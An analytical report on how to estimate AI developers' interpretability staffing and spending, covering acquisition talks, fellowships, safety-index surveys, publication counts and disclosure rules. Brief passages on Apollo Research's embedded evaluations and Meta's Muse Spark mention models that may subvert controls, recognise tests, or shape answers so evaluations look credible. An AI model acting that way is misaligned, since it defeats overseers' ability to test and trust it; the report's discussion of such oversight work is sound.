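OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a company whose research might make interpretability cheaper. That price is far larger than any figure for actual interpretability spending. The Information reported the talks in November 2026, describing a purchase that OpenAI had explored but not completed. According to its newsletter from the same day, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, the talks covered "a possible acquisition or partnership". Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work on neurons.

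Other coverage did not add independent evidence for the price, which still depends on the sources of a single news organisation. Yicai's *OpenAI据悉曾考虑以超50亿美元收购初创公司Goodfire* (2026), a brief item from a Chinese financial news service, repeats the price and attributes it to earlier reports.

Yicai's item is dated 16 November, the day OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its four outside assessors. The appointment might have grown out of the partnership talks or been unrelated to them. OpenAI's rules for the assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosures and "cool off periods". These rules matter for Goodfire because a firm that hopes to sell itself to OpenAI has a reason not to embarrass it.

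Even a completed purchase would have been a poor measure of research investment. Most of the price would have reflected what OpenAI expected Goodfire to be worth in future, and OpenAI could have paid partly in its own shares. Accountants would normally record most of the price as acquired assets, not as research spending for the year. The purchase would have increased the field's research only if OpenAI then paid for more staff or computing power. Counting the talks as a $5 billion investment would credit OpenAI with more than half of what Anthropic spent on all its research in six months.

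Anthropic was one of several investors in Goodfire's $50 million funding round, which Menlo Ventures led in April 2025, so it contributed less than $50 million, and probably much less. The money helped pay for interpretability research that would not appear in a count of Anthropic's staff or papers. The stake is also a financial asset. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire for $5 billion while Anthropic still held its shares, Anthropic would probably have made a large profit.

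### People who are not on the payroll

A developer can gain researchers without hiring them. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), another of OpenAI's four assessors gives enough detail to calculate how much labour it is contributing. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months:

6 × 4 ÷ 12 = 2 FTEs

OpenAI's staff list won't include the two full-time-equivalent researchers. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Much of this work requires only a model's behaviour and written reasoning, so most of their time probably doesn't belong in an interpretability total. Goodfire's assessors are more likely to belong there.

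Fellowships bring in more people. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, researchers from outside the company spend several months on a project. Anthropic pays them, and its employees mentor them. MATS, an independent non-profit, runs a similar programme with mentors from several developers and pays its participants from grants.

A headcount can miss contributors such as the fellows who led the circuit-tracing software project from May 2025. A list of Anthropic's employees from that month would include the fellows' mentors, who gave the project part of their time, but not the fellows.

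Outside fellows can contribute far more time than the employees who mentor them. In a hypothetical programme, 30 fellows work on interpretability for four months, while ten employees each spend a tenth of their time mentoring them. The fellows contribute 10 FTEs (30 × 4 ÷ 12) and the mentors about 0.3 (10 × 0.1 × 4 ÷ 12).

| | The company pays the fellows | A non-profit pays the fellows |
|---|---|---|
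| Interpretability employees on the staff list | 10 | 10 |
| FTEs working on the projects | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| FTEs the company pays for | 10.3 | 0.3 |

The staff list is the same in both columns, although the company invests about 30 times as much labour in the first. Doubling the number of places it paid for would add another 10 FTEs of research without hiring anyone. If it later hired all 30 fellows, its headcount would rise by 30, but part of that apparent growth would come from people who had already been doing the work.

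The same amount of labour can also produce different results. A fellow who is new to the subject may spend the first month learning methods that an employee already knows, and the mentor has to teach them. The mentor's time is also harder to count when a non-profit runs the programme. If Neel Nanda supervises a MATS project during working hours, Google DeepMind is paying for his time, but if he does it in the evenings, the company may be investing nothing, even though one of its best-known researchers helped to produce the paper.

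Outsiders can count some of the fellows' labour by hand, because papers often name a fellowship in an author note or the acknowledgements. This count may miss fellows whose projects fail, since they may never appear in a paper, even though a developer that paid them was investing in interpretability.

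## Comparing developers that disclose little

In September 2026, VandeHei and Allen wrote that every frontier lab had a team working out what its own AI was doing. They named one such team, Anthropic's, and quoted Google DeepMind on the tools it had released. For other developers, the closest thing to a list of teams is a survey by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the *AI Safety Index*. The institute sent it out in April 2026 for the index's summer edition, which covers nine companies. It asked for the name, purpose and approximate size of each team working mainly on technical safety research, and gave mechanistic interpretability as an example.

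### Which developers name an interpretability team

| Developer | Safety teams on the public record | Interpretability team |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interpretability, alignment science and others | Yes |
| OpenAI | Mechanistic interpretability, among other subteams and projects | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Neel Nanda's team, known from its own publications | Yes |
| Meta | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; AI security | None named |
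| Z.ai | Safety Center | None named |
| Alibaba | A team for its Qwen models and a company security team | None named |
| xAI | AI safety engineers and product safety, in 2025 | None named |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | None in the index | None named |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Not in the index | Unknown |

The claim holds for three developers. Whether it holds for Meta depends on the wording, because a team that only tests a model's behaviour is also trying to work out what the AI is doing. VandeHei and Allen may not have meant the claim to cover smaller developers such as Mistral.

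Google DeepMind returned the Future of Life Institute's survey, but the institute published no answer from the company to the question about teams. Someone who relied on the survey alone could have concluded that Google DeepMind had no interpretability team, when it has one of the best known in the field.

The institute chose companies largely by how well their models ranked on a public leaderboard, so the omission of Microsoft and Amazon is not evidence about their research. Strauss and colleagues credited Microsoft with more generative AI papers than any company except Google DeepMind, and some of those could well be about interpretability. Anyone could search the conference tracker's public data for interpretability papers from Microsoft and Amazon.

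### Meta

Meta has published a lot about safety in 2026, but very little of it concerns interpretability. The institute's collection of safety research includes nine Meta papers from 2023 to May 2026: none in 2023, five in 2024, one in 2025 and three in 2026. This count covers all safety subjects, and neither the collection nor the other published counts include an interpretability total for Meta.

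Some of Meta's interpretability research may not look like safety research. In August 2025, Meta divided its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, into four teams, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. One was FAIR, a long-standing group that works on long-term projects. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) appears to come from FAIR, though its authors' employers need checking before it is added to Meta's total. The researchers replaced a model's MLPs with transcoders and drew a graph of how features influenced one another during a single step of the model's written reasoning. They then trained a classifier to predict from the graph's structure whether the step was correct. This meets the middle definition of interpretability but may not meet the narrow one, because the researchers looked for traces of circuits without identifying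 the circuits.

The institute collects only research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm. A paper on catching reasoning errors might not qualify, so even a complete list of Meta's safety papers could leave out some of its interpretability work.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, is more than 150 pages long. Its headings cover dangerous capabilities, jailbreak resistance, behaviour and content safety, and none mentions interpretability. Meta's researchers could still have used a probe in one of the tests under those headings.

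Meta had a good reason to look inside Muse Spark, though this is not evidence that it invested in interpretability. Apollo Research found that the model showed awareness of being tested at the highest rate it had observed. Meta followed this up and found evidence that awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Meta also conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently strategic model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, similarly wrote in a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen that auditing models was becoming very hard and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

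The same two groups, one for preparedness, red teaming and alignment and the other for AI security, wrote Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) in July. The report adds interviews in which the model commented on its own training, but it again has no heading on interpretability. Meta has promised that its safety reports will include risk assessments, test results, the reasons for releasing a model and any remaining limitations. That promise does not require Meta to state whether anyone examined a model's internals.

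Meta's reorganisations are even harder to interpret. In March 2026 it set up an applied AI engineering organisation alongside Superintelligence Labs (Fortune, 2026). That spring it cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10 per cent of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Those figures imply a workforce of about 80,000, of which an interpretability team of 20 would have been 0.025 per cent. Such a team could have doubled or disappeared without visibly changing the total. Stan (2026) reported in August, in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, that Meta had considered cutting some teams by up to 60 per cent before it cancelled a second round of layoffs.

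Meta hired people from the startup Virtue AI in June 2026 and let them go about four months later (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). A spokesman said that the arrangement hadn't worked out and that Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety and alignment. Virtue specialises in AI security, so these departures probably had little effect on interpretability, but a general count of safety staff would have risen in June and fallen in October.

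Meta may also have contributed to interpretability without employing anyone to do it, by releasing models whose internals outsiders can study. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were safer partly because many people could examine them. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. If Meta releases fewer models, outsiders will have fewer to study, regardless of its own staffing.

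### xAI and the Chinese developers

xAI is one of the few developers to have given exact numbers. In answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025, xAI listed three FTEs who did both long-term safety research and practical work such as preventing jailbreaks, plus one FTE on product safety. It didn't return the survey in 2026. The institute found no xAI safety papers from 2023 to May 2026 and concluded that there was no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Because xAI had declared four people a year earlier, that conclusion could mean that the team had gone, that it had stopped disclosing, or that the institute thought four people were too few to matter.

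In 2025, Z.ai, a Chinese developer then called Zhipu AI, refused to answer the question about teams because the matter was confidential. In 2026 it reported "10+" technical FTEs in its Safety Center, who work on immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers. Z.ai didn't mention interpretability, but a safety classifier can read either a model's text or its internal activity. If Z.ai's classifiers read internal activity, some of this work would meet the middle definition.

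Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey. The institute found four safety papers from Alibaba (one in 2024, two in 2025 and one in early 2026) and none from DeepSeek. Both companies have signed Chinese safety commitments to be open about safety measures and models' limitations. As the institute summarises them, the commitments don't cover the size of research teams or what they study.

The search for papers was probably less thorough for these companies. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the original collection up to July 2025. The institute's staff then updated it and added the Chinese developers, xAI and Mistral. They could have missed papers in Chinese or university-led papers. Researchers elsewhere also use Alibaba's open Qwen models for a good deal of interpretability work, including Cammarata's estimates for individual neurons, but this work doesn't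 show how much Alibaba spends on interpretability.

### When "no papers, so no investment" fails

The institute's collection has no papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Anyone who concludes that these companies invested nothing in interpretability is making four assumptions:

- People who work on interpretability finish results that are worth publishing.
- The company releases those results.
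- It releases them before the count ends.
- The person counting finds them and recognises the subject.

Z.ai has at least ten safety staff but no safety papers, so a lack of papers doesn't show that a developer has no safety staff. Its staff work on products, so they may have had nothing to publish. An interpretability team that only put existing probes into products would likewise be missed by anyone counting papers.

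The second assumption fails at a company that treats its methods as trade secrets, and the third fails for a new team. The fourth seems to have failed for Google DeepMind, where Delaney and colleagues apparently missed about half of the published mechanistic interpretability work by Nanda's team.

How much we can infer from an absence of papers depends on how many papers a team of a given size should have produced. That number, m, is the product of the four factors that determine any paper count (people, papers per person per year, fraction published and fraction recognised) and the number of years.

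If papers appear independently of one another, the chance of finding none is:

e⁻ᵐ

Suppose a team has five people who each finish one paper a year, and a search recognises 80 per cent of what the company publishes.

| Fraction published | Expected papers in a year | Chance of none in a year | Chance of none in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | 3% | Almost zero |
| 10% | 0.4 | 67% | 30% |

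Three years without a paper practically rules out such a team at the open company but would be unremarkable at the secretive one. In practice, papers also tend to come out in groups when a large project ends, which makes long gaps more likely than the formula implies.

### Restricted papers and good publicity

Nolan cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Papers that could expose weaknesses in its products or reveal commercially valuable techniques became especially hard to release. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. The restrictions would probably affect a study of a flaw inside Gemini more than a set of dictionaries for Gemma, a model anyone can already examine.

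An embargo can make a company's output appear to halve and then double even though its researchers are working at a constant rate. Suppose a company finishes one paper a month and publishes it immediately. Starting in April, it holds each new paper for six months. That year it publishes three papers before April and three from October to December, for a total of 6 instead of 12. The next year it publishes 12 again.

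Google DeepMind's figures in the institute's collection look a little like this. The collection has 13 of the company's safety papers from 2023, 11 from 2024, 9 from 2025 and 7 from the first five months of 2026. But the decline began before the Financial Times reported the new rules, so they can't be the whole explanation. The faster rate in 2026 could be due to delayed papers, to more research, or to the institute taking over the search from Stein-Perlman.

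Companies also have a reason to publish safety research more readily than other work, because it makes them look responsible. The institute encourages this by treating such publications as a sign of commitment and giving them to reviewers as evidence for the grades they assign. Amodei's account of how interpretability spread relies partly on the same motive.

A company that keeps some of its interpretability work secret will appear to invest less in the subject than it really does. If the company publishes safety work more readily than other research, interpretability will also appear to make up a larger share of its research than it really does.

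The desire for good publicity can also affect which results a company publishes. A company gains more from a paper in which researchers explain its model than from one in which they fail to. Google DeepMind's team still published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders in 2025, but those results reflected badly on a research method rather than a product.

### Giving a range

Because so much information is missing, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single estimate. The lower bound is the number of people known to have worked on interpretability, usually counted from author lists. The upper bound is the company's total technical safety staff, which assumes that nobody outside the safety teams does interpretability.

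| Developer and date | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, July 2025 | 0 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | 8 | About 78 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 20 | Not available |
| Z.ai, 2026 | 0 | Not available |
| Meta, 2026 | 0 | Not available |

Google DeepMind's lower bound is the eight researchers who wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its upper bound starts from the highest figure that a team member gave in August 2024, which was 50, and assumes growth of 40 per cent a year for the next 16 months:

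50 × 1.4^(16/12) ≈ 78

The true maximum would be higher if the team grew faster. Z.ai's figure has no upper bound because "10+" could mean 11 or 100. Anthropic's lower bound is the number of authors on its May 2026 paper about natural language autoencoders, so it counts people rather than FTEs.

Even a published total of Meta's safety staff might not be a valid upper bound, because FAIR could have interpretability researchers who aren't on a safety team. Meta's lower bound would rise above zero once someone confirmed which of the October 2025 paper's authors worked there and still do.

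Ranges also show when a trend is real. A company's investment has definitely risen only if the later lower bound is above the earlier upper bound. For xAI, showing a rise would take evidence of at least five FTEs working on interpretability after July 2025. If the two ranges overlap, investment could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### What the AI Safety Index can settle

Taking part in the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators and counts in a company's favour, but a company can return the form without giving the size of its teams.

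| | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Returned the survey | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |
| Did not return it | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |
| Gave a number of FTEs | xAI | Z.ai |

No company gave a number in both summers, so the survey can't show a trend for any of them. Both numbers it produced came from developers that name no interpretability team. Among the companies that have one, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not reply in summer 2025, and OpenAI described its teams without giving their size, according to Future of Life Institute records from that year.

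Grades cannot replace these numbers, because a company could double its interpretability staff without improving its grade. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, and the improvements the institute highlights are a more detailed safety framework and rewards for reporting catastrophic flaws. Some reviewers doubted the value of interpretability itself, arguing that "detection is not prevention", and one recommendation to Anthropic was to take prevention equally seriously.

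The institute acknowledges that reviewers struggle to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. It also acknowledges that it can't verify the answers it receives.

### What a comparable disclosure would contain

Government statisticians have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Frascati Manual, the OECD's guide to measuring research and development, gives countries common definitions so that they can compare their figures. To count as research under the manual, work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and possible to transfer or reproduce. These criteria offer a reasonable way to divide the time of engineers who both design new kinds of probes, which would count as research, and maintain existing ones, which would not.

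The manual measures FTEs by the share of working time that people spend on research. The Future of Life Institute instead asks companies to count each person once, in their main team. Suppose ten engineers on a product team each spend 40 per cent of their time on interpretability research. They count as four interpretability FTEs under the manual's rule but zero under the institute's. The institute's rule is easier to apply and prevents double counting, but it leaves out people who apply methods from research to products.

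A disclosure for interpretability could be short:

| Item | Unit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | FTEs over the year | Middle definition, with mechanistic interpretability shown separately |
| Outside researchers | FTEs over the year | People the company pays, separate from those it only mentors |
| All research staff | FTEs over the year | Same method, so that readers can calculate a share |
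| Computing power | Percentage of research chip-hours | Building tools shown separately from running them in products |
| Use | List of released models | What researchers found and which decision it affected |

The company would also recalculate the previous year's figures whenever it changed a definition. Otherwise, a change like the one at Google DeepMind in 2025 could look like a cut or an expansion.

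The obvious objection to making this compulsory is that rivals could learn how a company divides its staff and chips. Zhipu AI gave confidentiality as its reason for not answering in 2025. Broad bands, such as 1 to 9, 10 to 49 and 50 or more, would reveal much less, and Z.ai's later answer was close to a band. Companies could also report exact figures privately to a regulator. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories already have to keep detailed safety records and show them to the European AI Office on request. Publishing only totals, as statistical offices usually do to protect individual firms, works poorly with three or four large developers because each could subtract its own figure and estimate the others'.

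Companies might also relabel staff to raise their reported headcount, much as OpenAI later widened its promise of computing power for the Superalignment team. A fixed definition would help only if an auditor could check time records and project lists, and an audit would cost more than a form.

A more basic objection is that the figures measure effort, not success. If regulators or the public rewarded large interpretability teams, a company might keep people on an unproductive method when they could be more useful elsewhere. A rule that made Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders look like a retreat from safety would have discouraged a sensible decision. This is a good argument against setting a minimum level of spending, but a weaker one against disclosure, particularly if the company also reports how it used the research.
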